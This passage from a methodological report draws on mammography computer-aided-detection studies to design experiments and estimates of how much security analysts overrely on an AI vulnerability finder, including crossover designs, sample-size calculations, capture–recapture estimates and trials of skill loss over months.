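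Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether 52 non-experts would search less thoroughly when CAD was to follow. Participants searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer, with and without CAD to follow. Eye tracking showed that they covered significantly less of the image in their first look when CAD was to follow, but they did not miss significantly more of the targets that CAD left unmarked.

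Kunar saw the lower miss rate among people who looked first as evidence against the worry that this first look is weaker than an ordinary unaided search. But the experiment compared looking first with seeing the tool's marks from the start. It had no condition without a tool, so it could not test this.

The FDA guidance supports the remedy that Nishikawa praised, withholding CAD's marks in some cases. It suggests choosing those cases at random and telling readers which ones they are only after the first look. An employer could not copy this fully, because discarding a report of real flaws would be reckless, so analysts would soon learn that the report always arrives eventually.

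An employer could compare the notes an analyst makes before seeing the tool's report with the report itself. If the notes contain fewer and fewer of the flaws the tool flags, and the code and the tool have not changed much, the first search is probably becoming a formality.

### Output on request

In another experiment, Kunar let participants decide after each answer whether to see the marks. They asked for them on only 34% of images.

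| | Marks from the start | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Participants asked for help about as often when there was a cancer (40% of images) as when there was not (35%), so they were poor at recognising when they needed it. Their false alarm rate was lower overall, probably because they never saw many of the false marks. When they asked and the mark was false, they raised more false alarms than when marks appeared automatically.

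A tool can also withhold its results until the user points to something. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a 2020 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, in which students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. When the system marked targets from the start, students were much less likely to find the ones it missed, especially when targets were rare. In a second experiment, with 31 new participants, the system showed its result only after the student had selected a region, and its misses no longer affected students' performance. The system helped slightly when 10% of images had a target and not at all when half did.

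A tool that checks only the spots a person selects cannot pull attention away from the rest of the image, but it cannot reveal a target the person has overlooked. Similarly, an analyst who asks an AI assistant about one suspicious function gets limited protection from distraction, but no help finding vulnerabilities in code they overlooked.

Some radiologists seem to look first without being told to. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, reports that radiologists tended to examine more of the breast before switching on the AI's marks, then concentrated on the marked regions. They still covered less of the breast than when they had no AI.

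### Messages instead of marks

Marks on an image catch the eye, so a tool that only states its conclusion might distract people less. Patterson and Kunar (*The message matters*, 2024) tested this on 152 non-experts, who each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Messages beside the images were right about two thirds of the time. Some participants saw a message only when the system suspected cancer, while others saw one with every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

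Participants still relied on the tool too much. They missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the difference in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also larger. They missed the fewest when the system showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one had no condition without the tool's output, so the difference between flagged and unflagged cancers combines the tool's help with its harm.

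This suggests that a vulnerability finder should list its findings without labelling the remaining modules as clean. Liu and Gao's experiment also supports this, since false assurances swayed AI auditors more than false alarms did.

Warnings help somewhat. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people strongly warned about CAD's errors missed fewer cancers when the marks were in the wrong place, without missing more when the marks were right. The marks still influenced people even when they were told not to use CAD.

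### Two separate examinations

In double reading, two people can examine a mammogram without seeing each other's conclusions, so the clinic needs a rule for disagreements. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes the rules at two British centres. One recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The other had readers score each case on a five-point scale. It recalled a woman if either reader gave a 3 or more, and did not recall her if both gave a 1. If either gave a 2, the readers discussed the case.

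A second radiologist, like a second AI tool, adds less when both readers miss the same cancers. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 radiologists 120 mammograms that screening had passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years. The researchers simulated double reading by forming all 171 possible pairs of radiologists and counting a recall if either radiologist had recalled the woman.

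| | Cancers recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 32.2% | 16.9% |
| One radiologist with CAD | 42.1% | 23.9% |
| Two radiologists | 46.1% | 26.1% |

If the radiologists' misses had been unrelated, two together would have recalled about 54% of the cancers (1 − 0.678²). The actual figure was lower, at 46.1%, because some cancers were hard for everyone.

The CAD result depends on counting every cancer that a radiologist recalled without CAD as also recalled with it, which the researchers did because CAD is meant only to add findings. But in 304 readings of cancers that CAD did not mark, radiologists reported 77 suspicions without CAD and only 31 when they read the same cases with it one or two weeks later. Counting those losses would reduce sensitivity with CAD from 42.1% to about 34% at most, barely better than one radiologist alone. The reading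 with CAD always came second, so other changes between the sessions may explain some of the drop. Even so, the result supports a rule that anyone who looks first should not withdraw a finding just because the tool did not flag it.

Larger studies disagree about how CAD compares with a second person. In Gilbert and colleagues' British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers, but not always the same ones. Each method missed 28 or 29 of the 227 cancers. If the 227 include only cancers that at least one method found, each method found all the cancers the other missed. Yee's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* reports that two readers were better at finding distorted tissue, while one reader with CAD was better at finding asymmetric dense areas.

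By contrast, Ridley's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* describes a British study of 6,111 women in which a second reader increased sensitivity by 8.2%, while CAD increased it by only 1.3%. The trial deserves more weight because it was much larger. All three studies used old CAD, so they provide little evidence about how a second person compares with current AI.

### Looking first in a code audit

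A first look at a mammogram takes seconds, but searching all of curl without the tool would take about nine working weeks. An analyst could instead search a few modules before opening the tool's report, perhaps choosing some for their risk and others at random. Even that delay could leave a serious flaw unfixed while attackers look for it.

A team can avoid the delay by assigning two analysts. One can start on the report immediately while the other searches a frozen copy of the code without seeing the report. The team would have to keep the findings and fixes from the second analyst, which is difficult if everyone uses the same issue tracker. Small teams may not have a second analyst to spare.

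Merging the analyst's findings with the tool's should be easier than in mammography, because a test case can settle many disagreements. Accepting anything that either search finds would therefore add fewer false positives. Proof should also reduce the main drawback of committing to a judgment before seeing the tool's output. The veterinary radiologists could easily dismiss a flag that contradicted them, but an analyst would find it harder to dismiss a working attack.

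### Planted test cases

Rare targets are easy to miss even without a tool. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one.

Airport X-ray screening makes targets less rare by using software to insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The system tells the screener about the test after they report the item or miss it. The airport can also use the results to measure how well each screener is doing.

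Making targets more frequent requires planting many of them. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a real target, raising the share from 1% to 10% takes another 100 images with planted targets. If Wolfe's figures applied, screeners would then find between one and two more of the ten real targets. They would probably also raise more false alarms, because they would need less evidence to report something. This may be worthwhile when an image takes seconds, but not when each planted flaw could take up hours of an analyst's time. In code audits, planted flaws are more realistically useful for giving analysts feedback and checking whether they are still searching.

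Planting flaws in working code is also riskier than seeding them for an experiment, because they could end up in the released software, whereas a fake gun exists only on the screener's display. Analysts might also spot the planted flaw in the project's change history, and the tool might flag it.

A safer version would hold back a few of the tool's real, low-severity findings until the analyst has finished searching. The code would not change, and the analyst would quickly learn what they had missed. But the tool can find all of these flaws, so they may be easier to find than the ones it misses. An analyst could do well on this test and still overlook many of the flaws that the tool misses.

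## How to measure missed flaws in a controlled experiment

To measure overreliance on a vulnerability finder, researchers need to score analysts on the flaws the tool missed, with and without its report. Tufano and colleagues nearly did this with code reviewers, but did not publish how often unaided reviewers found the issues that ChatGPT missed.

A better experiment would have analysts search code whose flaws the researchers already know. Everyone who gets a tool report would get the same one, so the researchers could classify each flaw as flagged or unflagged before anyone started. The main outcome would be the share of unflagged flaws that analysts find. In the notation for joint sensitivity, this share is *b* without the report and *u* with it, and the loss is *b* − *u*.

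### Who reviews what

Radiologists can read the same images twice, once with AI and once without. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, two groups of three readers judged 119 heart scans, divided into two sets. One group had the AI's coloured overlay on the first set, and the other had it on the second. After at least two weeks the groups swapped, so every reader judged every scan both ways. The FDA guidance recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case, so that readers forget what they saw.

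An analyst who has spent an hour tracing a flaw will probably still remember it a month later. The experiment therefore needs two packages of code, and each analyst should review each package only once:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package A, no report | Package B, with report |
| 2 | Package A, with report | Package B, no report |
| 3 | Package B, no report | Package A, with report |
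| 4 | Package B, with report | Package A, no report |

In this crossover design, every analyst works in one condition and then the other. Each package appears equally often with and without the report, so differences in difficulty between packages cannot be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Each condition also comes first equally often, which balances out the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers should assign analysts to the four groups at random.

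The packages should still be as similar as possible. Basque and colleagues built two programs with 26 functions each and nearly the same scores on standard measures of code complexity. Participants working without AI showed no significant difference in understanding between the two programs. But the averages for all participants, with and without AI, were more than a point lower on one program than on the other (4.2 against 5.4 out of 8 for experts, and 2.5 against 3.8 for novices). Careful matching may leave a real difference in difficulty, so the packages also need to swap conditions.

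In a crossover, analysts who start with the report may learn from it what to look for, and then do better alone in the second session. The researchers can check for this by comparing the groups on their first sessions only, but the check will be weak because it uses only half the data. With a third package, they could also test showing analysts the report only after their own search.

### Code with known flaws

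Researchers can invent flaws or put back real ones that a project has fixed. Real ones are usually better because programmers made them by accident. Briand and colleagues did something similar with requirements documents, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), putting back 15 to 29 defects per document that people had made while writing it or had discovered later in development.

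Suppose each package contains 18 flaws and the tool flags 12 of them. Crowding all 18 into a few files could make the tool miss more. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one language model found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but only 39% in files that had nine. The experimenters should spread the flaws out and run the tool on exactly the code the analysts will see.

Researchers should also settle the list of flaws before running the tool. The FDA guidance advises against adding cases to a study based on how the software performed on them. Flaws chosen because the tool failed on them would make the tool look worse than it is, so analysts might treat the tool differently.

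A good tool may flag nearly every flaw and leave too few unflagged ones to study. Researchers could then delete a random selection of correct findings from the tool's report. Because the selection is random, the deleted flaws are no harder to find, on average, than those still flagged. But the tool can find them, so they may also be easier for people to find than the flaws it misses. Researchers should report the results for deleted findings and true misses separately.

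The list of known flaws may be incomplete. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in records of an AI agent's work, then found a mistake in its own answer key. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real mobile apps, found 23 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted or previously reported. An analyst who reports a flaw that isn't on the list may therefore be right. Independent experts should check such reports, ideally with a test case, before anyone counts them as false. The main comparison should still use only the flaws on the original list, because extra flaws are counted only when somebody finds them.

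### What to record

Analysts should get credit for a flaw only if they give its location and explain what goes wrong. In mammography, looser scoring counted some recalls as detections even though the reader had picked out the wrong lesion. Under the FDA guidance, researchers should set their scoring rules before the study begins. Two graders who don't know which condition a report came from should then score it separately. Graders can agree closely even on written explanations, as the two in Basque and colleagues' study did on 753 of 768 points.

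The experiment should count false reports that analysts accepted from the tool separately from those they produced themselves. An analyst who stops searching would produce fewer false reports of their own, and a single total could make this look like an improvement.

The experiment should account for time, because analysts who miss flaws due to a heavy workload can appear to be overrelying on the tool. Suppose each session lasts four hours and the analyst spends eight minutes on each of the 12 correct findings. That takes 96 minutes and leaves 144 for searching. If the number of flaws found is proportional to search time, the analyst will find 30% of the unflagged flaws instead of 50%, even if they trust the tool no more than they should.

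A fixed session length shows how analysts perform with a full workload, which an employer may want to know. To isolate overreliance, researchers need to give the analysts with the report extra time to check it. That would be the better choice for a first experiment, because workload could not explain any drop that remained. The sessions would then differ in length, so the researchers should report search time and checking time separately.

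Software can also log which functions each analyst opens, as it did in Basque and colleagues' study. For every missed flaw, the log would show whether the analyst had opened the faulty function. If analysts with the report usually hadn't opened it, the report drew them away from that code. If they opened it and moved on, they may have assumed it was safe because the report didn't flag it.

The researchers could ask each analyst to estimate what share of the flaws they found, and compare that estimate with the actual share, instead of using a confidence score like the one Tufano and colleagues used.

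### Many readers, many cases

The FDA guidance recommends testing CAD with a multiple-reader, multiple-case study, in which several readers each judge many cases with and without the software. The result should also hold for other readers and patients. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, this requires representative readers and cases, and an analysis that accounts for variation in both.

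Ciatto and colleagues did not use such an analysis. They tested their results as if all 589 readings of cancers were separate pieces of evidence, but the readings came from 19 radiologists and 31 cancers. If 19 radiologists miss a nearly invisible cancer, they mostly miss it for the same reason, so counting their misses as 19 separate pieces of evidence makes the results look more certain than they are.

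*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example of how adding readers can reduce the number of cases a study needs. The example is based on a study in which five radiologists looked for a tear in the aorta on two types of scan from 114 patients. A similar study would need 213 patients with five readers, or 170 with six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy (on a scale where 1 is perfect). With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough, because extra patients make the results for those three readers more precise but cannot show whether other readers would respond the same way.

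A typical radiology study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with disease and 25 to 100 without, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. An analyst who needs hours for one package cannot search for 100 flaws, so a security experiment has to use fewer flaws and make up for it with more analysts.

### The statistical model

A mixed logistic model suits this experiment, because each analyst either finds a flaw or doesn't. For analyst *i* and unflagged flaw *j*, let *p* be the chance that the analyst finds the flaw. Then

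log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + (*β* + *B*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ)*T* + *γS* + *A*ᵢ + *F*ⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | Starting level for a typical analyst and flaw, in the first session without the report |
| *T* | 1 if the analyst has the report, 0 if not |
| *β* | Typical effect of the report |
| *S* and *γ* | *S* is 1 in the second session and 0 in the first, and *γ* is the effect of going second |
| *A*ᵢ | How much better or worse this analyst is than a typical one |
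| *F*ⱼ | How much easier or harder this flaw is than a typical one |
| *B*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ | How far the report's effect on this analyst, or for this flaw, differs from *β* |

In this equation, the chance of finding a flaw depends on the analyst, the flaw, whether the analyst has the report and whether they have already done one session. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

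The model is "mixed" because it treats *β* and *γ* as fixed numbers, but *A*, *B*, *F* and *D* as random draws from bell curves whose widths it estimates. The margin of error around *β* then reflects that other analysts and flaws would have produced a somewhat different estimate.

If a typical analyst finds a typical flaw 50% of the time without the report and 35% with it, *β* is −0.62. The same *β* would lower the rate from 80% to 68% for an easy flaw and from 20% to 12% for a hard one. Researchers should therefore also report the average loss in percentage points, which is easier to interpret and gives *b* − *u* directly.

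### How many analysts

The experiment needs enough data to detect a loss that would matter. A fall from 50% to 35% is a reasonable target, because 15 points lies between the 7 points that Taplin and colleagues found in mammography and the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of observations per condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 167

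Each observation is one analyst's success or failure on one unflagged flaw. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% chance.

The formula assumes that the observations are independent, but results from the same analyst tend to be similar because analysts differ in skill. The intra-analyst correlation measures this similarity, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With six unflagged flaws per analyst and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of observations grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, to about 250 per condition. If each analyst works in only one condition, this requires 42 analysts per group, or 84 in total.

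A crossover needs far fewer people, because comparing analysts with themselves removes differences in general ability:

| Intra-analyst correlation | Total analysts, one condition each | Total analysts, both conditions each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 84 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 23 |

The researchers would round 25 analysts up to 28 to fill four equal groups. Each analyst would complete two sessions instead of one, but the total would still fall from 84 sessions to 56. The saving is smaller if the report affects some analysts much more than others. For example, if an analyst's results are half as strongly correlated between conditions as within one condition, the required number of analysts rises from 25 to 34 before rounding.

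Recruiting participants would be hard but possible. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers, of whom 40 agreed to take part and 32 completed at least one review. Only 18 had all three of their reviews included in the final analysis, and those reviews typically took less than an hour each.

A study with 28 analysts could still miss a smaller loss that matters. Detecting a fall from 37.4% to 30.1%, as in the experiment by Taplin and colleagues, would take about 99 analysts in a crossover design. If a study with 28 analysts found no significant difference, that would be evidence against a very large loss but not against a loss of seven percentage points.

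### Why flaws can limit the result

These calculations allow for differences between analysts but not between flaws. Differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, because each flaw appears equally often with and without the report. But the report may also affect detection of some flaws more than others. It might make no difference to whether analysts find an obvious error in a login function, yet lead most of them to miss a subtle one in a file where the report lists no findings.

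Suppose the loss averages 15 points but varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the experiment used only six unflagged flaws, the average loss would have a standard error of at least 15/√6, or 6.1 points, however many analysts took part, so the chance of a significant result could never exceed about 69%.

Two packages with six unflagged flaws each give 12 in total. The researchers could also prepare more packages and assign each analyst two of them, which adds flaws without adding to anyone's work. Under the same assumptions, a crossover would need roughly these numbers:

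| Different unflagged flaws in the experiment | Analysts if the loss is the same for every flaw | Analysts if the loss varies between flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 73 |
| 24 | 25 | 38 |
| 48 | 25 | 30 |

Preparing two more packages would therefore save about 35 analysts, which is probably a good bargain given how scarce experienced analysts are.

The table relies on simple approximations, which are least reliable when there are few flaws and the outcome is yes or no, so the researchers should use simulation for the final plan. A guide to *power analyses* in the statistical language R describes how to create the design, simulate data, fit the planned model, and repeat this many times. The share of simulated experiments with a significant result estimates the chance that the real one will detect the loss. Nobody knows how much the loss varies between flaws, so the researchers should simulate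 several values and use a pilot to narrow them down.

### What could make the result misleading

Analysts might spot a seeded flaw because its style differs from the surrounding code, and then find it as easily without the report as with it. Before the experiment, the researchers could ask a few experts to guess which passages were altered, and replace any flaw the experts pick out easily. The flaws should also be neither trivial nor impossible to find. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that made a program crash, and reviewers who did not have the complete review found every seeded issue in only 12 of 48 reviews.

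Old flaws from public projects pose a different problem because the model may have seen them and their fixes in training. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reduced this risk by testing tools on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Prior exposure matters less here than in a test of the tool itself, because the experiment scores the analysts. It still affects which flaws go unflagged, since a tool may report from memory a flaw that it would have missed in private code. Some analysts may also remember well-known flaws, so the researchers should ask afterwards whether they recognized any.

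A tool that misses six of 18 flaws may also be worse than the one analysts use at work, which could lead them to trust it too much or too little, as in the mammography test sets. A practice package, with the answers revealed at the end, would let analysts base their trust on experience. It would also make them more cautious than users of a better tool, so the experiment could underestimate how much those users over-rely on theirs.

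People who know they are being tested tend to be more alert. Ciatto and colleagues expected this to raise both the number of cancers found and the number of unnecessary recalls, but argued that the comparison was still valid because the extra alertness affected both conditions. That argument is weaker in a study of overreliance. Analysts who guess that the study is about missed flaws may make a special effort after reading the AI tool's report, when they would otherwise relax. Researchers could tell participants that the study is about how people audit code, and explain the main outcome afterwards.

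Finally, the tool will probably be out of date by the time the results appear. Basque and colleagues, whose default model was GPT-4o, collected their data in 2024 and 2025 and published in February 2026. A newer tool would flag more flaws, which changes *c* in the joint-sensitivity formula, and analysts might trust it more, which changes *u*. Researchers can prepare for this by publishing results for each flaw and keeping the packages private, so that future models do not train on them. Another team could then run a new tool on the same code and repeat the experiment with new analysts.

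### Estimating missed flaws in real code

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of all the flaws. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using capture–recapture to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in software. Ecologists use this method to count frogs in a pond. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose an analyst finds 20 flaws, a tool finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The analyst found 12 of the tool's 30, or 40%. If the analyst also found 40% of all the flaws, then 20 is 40% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. Together the analyst and the tool found 38 different flaws, so they both missed about 12. Geer recommends a correction for small numbers, which gives a total of 49.

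The method assumes that the analyst is as likely to find a flaw the tool found as one it missed. This fails when the analyst has seen the tool's report, because confirming a reported flaw is much easier than discovering one. Suppose that the code really has 50 flaws and the analyst confirms 27 of the tool's 30:

| | Analyst worked separately | Analyst saw the report but searched just as well | Analyst saw the report and searched less |
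|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's 30 flaws that the analyst also listed | 12 | 27 | 27 |
| Other 20 flaws that the analyst found | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 38.9 | 35.6 |
| Estimated number still missing | 12 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Actual number still missing | 12 | 12 | 15 |

The estimate in the last column implies that almost no flaws remain, although more remain than when the analyst worked separately. In the notation for joint sensitivity, the estimate is the true total multiplied by *c* + (1 − *c*)*u*/*k*. It is correct only if *u* equals *k*, and it falls as the analyst finds fewer unflagged flaws. Overreliance therefore lowers the estimate while leaving more flaws in the code.

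Keeping the report from the analyst removes this error, but the two lists may still be related because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. In the British CAD trial, unaided readers recalled the cancers that CAD marked about twice as often as those it missed. At those rates, capture–recapture would have estimated about 52 cancers instead of 60. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the faults left in software. If the analyst instead avoids areas that the tool has covered, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

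These errors are not visible in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from an AI agent's logs. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the sources could not record. The 95% confidence intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before.

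Estimates of missed flaws improve with more searchers. Geer suggested at least three independent penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the same system. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With several searchers, researchers can use statistical models that account for some flaws being harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended such a model. Several runs of the same AI model are a poor substitute for separate people because the runs are likely to miss the same flaws.

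Even a good estimate covers only flaws that searchers like the participants could find with similar effort. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. If so, there is no true total to estimate. The code also has to stay the same during the search. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) questions the value of such estimates when developers add new flaws faster than anyone can count the old ones.

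An organisation can learn something about overreliance from independent searches without estimating the total number of flaws. Suppose one analyst searches a frozen version of the code without the tool's report and finds eight real flaws that the tool missed. A colleague who worked from the report found two of those eight, and a third analyst, who also worked without it, found four. The colleague's lower rate, 25% compared with 50%, is a sign of possible overreliance, though it would take many such flaws and analysts to rule out chance or a difference in skill.

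## How to measure skill loss over months

A one-day experiment cannot reveal lost skill, because the loss lowers scores both with and without the tool. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a protocol for research on fact-checking, distinguishes two effects. "Tool-removal cost" is how much the tool changes performance on the day of the test, and Trattner warns that, despite its name, it does not measure skill loss. The "epistemic transfer effect" is how much earlier use of the tool changes later unaided performance. To measure this second effect in analysts, researchers need to test them unaided over many months and estimate how their scores would have changed if they had not used the tool.

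| Design | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment for a year | Analysts who use the tool and analysts who don't, over the same months | People may refuse to work without AI, or use it anyway |
| Random start dates (stepped-wedge trial) | Teams that have the tool and teams still waiting for it | The tool's effect is hard to separate from the passage of time |
| Before, during and after | Each analyst and their own earlier scores | Anything else that changed over the same period |

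### Random assignment for a year

The most convincing way to measure skill loss is to randomly assign analysts to work with or without the vulnerability finder, then test everyone unaided at the start and after three, six and twelve months. Suppose that over the year, analysts with the tool go from finding 50% of the flaws to 45%, while those without it go from 50% to 54%. The tool has then lowered scores by nine points compared with a year of searching by hand. Five of those points are a decline in the tool users' skill, and the other four are improvement they missed.

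Analysts on the same team share findings and advice, so researchers may have to assign whole teams rather than individuals to each study condition. That requires more participants, because teammates' results tend to be similar.

Keeping a group without AI is the hardest part of measuring skill loss in 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that studies AI capabilities, had trouble with this even when developers only had to give up AI for some tasks. It recruited 57 open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made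 recruitment harder. Randomly assigning people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI would stop them from holding back tasks, but METR expects it would put off even more of the keenest AI users.

An employer could withhold only the vulnerability finder and let everyone keep their other AI tools. More analysts would accept this, but a general coding assistant can also look for flaws, so the trial would measure only the effect of adding the finder to those tools. Some analysts will break the rules and use a tool they were assigned to go without. If the real loss is 10 points, and 30% of the no-tool group use the tool as much as everyone in the other group, the measured gap will be about 7 points. Researchers should still compare the groups as assigned, because analysts who break the rules may differ in skill from those who follow them.

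Another option is to give every analyst the tool and randomly assign half of them to search without it one day a week. This would show whether regular practice preserves skill, but it would not measure the tool's total effect. Knowing whether practice helps may be more useful to an employer that plans to keep the tool.

### Random start dates

In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the tool, and a lottery decides when. An employer that has already decided to buy it may find this easier to accept than a year without it. The lottery matters because organisations rarely choose early users at random. Anthropic, for example, started Project Glasswing with large US firms whose software many others depend on, and extended it to about 150 more organisations two months later, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

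More teams have the tool as the trial goes on, so its effect can get mixed up with anything else that changes over time. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* calls it crucial to include time in the statistical model. For skill loss, that is not enough. The loss probably grows with use, whereas many standard analyses assume that the effect is the same from the first day onwards. These invented scores show how badly that assumption can fail:

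| Share of flaws found unaided | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early teams, which get the tool after round 1 | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| Late teams, which get the tool after round 2 | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the early teams get the tool and fall by two points while the late teams stay the same, so the tool appears to lower unaided skill by two points. Between rounds 2 and 3, the late teams get the tool and also fall by two points, but the early teams fall by another eight, so the tool appears to raise skill by six. A simple model that assumes a constant effect averages −2 and +6 and estimates that the tool improves unaided skill by two points, even though both groups lost skill after getting it.

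Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) discuss this kind of reversal in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*. One remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each length of use, but they show that this model can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign if the effect depends on the date instead, as it might if a much better version of the tool came out halfway through. They did not examine effects that depend on both length of use and date, which is probably the usual situation with AI tools.

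Researchers should withhold the AI vulnerability finder from one group of analysts until after the final test, because once every team has the tool, there is no comparison group left.

### Before, during and after

Researchers can also test the same analysts before they get the tool, while they have it and after they give it up. This takes fewer people than comparing separate groups. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies used versions of this design, and in both the mix of patients changed between phases. Security researchers can avoid this problem by using test code of equal difficulty in every phase.

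But the analysts may change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Wu and colleagues found that people who never asked for AI help became much better at logic puzzles between the first test and the last. It would help to have some analysts who don't use the tool take the tests on the same dates, even without random assignment.

Many analysts have already used AI for some time, and nobody measured how well they found vulnerabilities before they started. Researchers could randomly assign half of these analysts to stop using it for three months. If those who stopped improved on unaided tests and the others did not, regular use had probably been lowering their unaided performance. If neither group improved, there might have been no loss of skill, or three months might be too short to reverse it.

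### What the unaided tests should contain

All three designs need several sets of code with known flaws, so that no analyst searches the same set twice. Analysts outside the trial should try the sets first to establish how hard they are. Even then, one set may be harder than another. If everyone took set A at the start of the year and set B at the end, and B was five points harder, scores would fall by five points even if no one's skill had changed. Trattner recommends rotating the sets so that each set goes to some of the participants in every round.

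Each test set should include flaws that the tool usually finds and flaws that it usually misses, with a separate score for each kind. Analysts who use the tool get less practice at finding the first kind, so their skill might decline there first, whereas a general drop in effort should lower both scores.

It would be safer for researchers to run the AI tool ten times on each set and count how often it reports each flaw than to guess which flaws it tends to find. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* distinguishes flaws that an automatic test can confirm, such as memory errors, from those that require understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as missing permission checks. After Project Glasswing began, the participating firms' disclosures of both kinds roughly doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which suggests that AI does not help mainly with the flaws a test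 can confirm.

Scoring can follow the rules for a single-session experiment, with graders who do not know which group an analyst belongs to. The graders should be people, because keyword matching cannot reliably tell the right flaw from another one in the same file, according to *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a test of AI models. They also should not know when each test was taken, and they should score all the reports at the end, in random order, in case their standards drift over the year.

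Analysts should take the tests on supervised machines without AI but with their usual debuggers and documentation. Even a few tests a year might help preserve the skill they measure, especially for people who otherwise never search by hand. Trattner's protocol deals with a similar problem by randomly excusing some participants from an extra test. If analysts excused from the tests at three and six months did worse at twelve than those who took them, the tests probably slowed the decline.

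Finally, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter. If they choose five points, a 90% confidence interval from a four-point loss to a three-point gain would be good evidence against a loss that large. An interval from a nine-point loss to a four-point gain would not be, although neither result is statistically significant.

### Lost skill or lost habit

A low score on the first unaided test does not prove that an analyst has lost skill, because they may still be able to find the flaws but be out of the habit of searching long enough.

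Performance can drop after only a few minutes of AI use. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). On the next three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked unaided throughout. They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%). The selection rule may have exaggerated these gaps, because AI help could have let weaker participants through. In a second experiment that corrected this, the gap in problems solved was smaller but still significant (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was not significant.

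The participants had little time to forget fractions, but they had practiced less than the other group, and some gave up sooner. The experiments included only three problems after the AI was removed, so they could not show how quickly people would recover.

To find out whether analysts recover, researchers should give them several unaided sessions in a row, ideally on consecutive working days. In this invented example, everyone found 50% of the flaws before the year began:

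| Share of flaws found after the year | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who never had the tool | 51% | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| Analysts who lost the habit | 38% | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| Analysts who lost skill | 38% | 40% | 41% | 42% |

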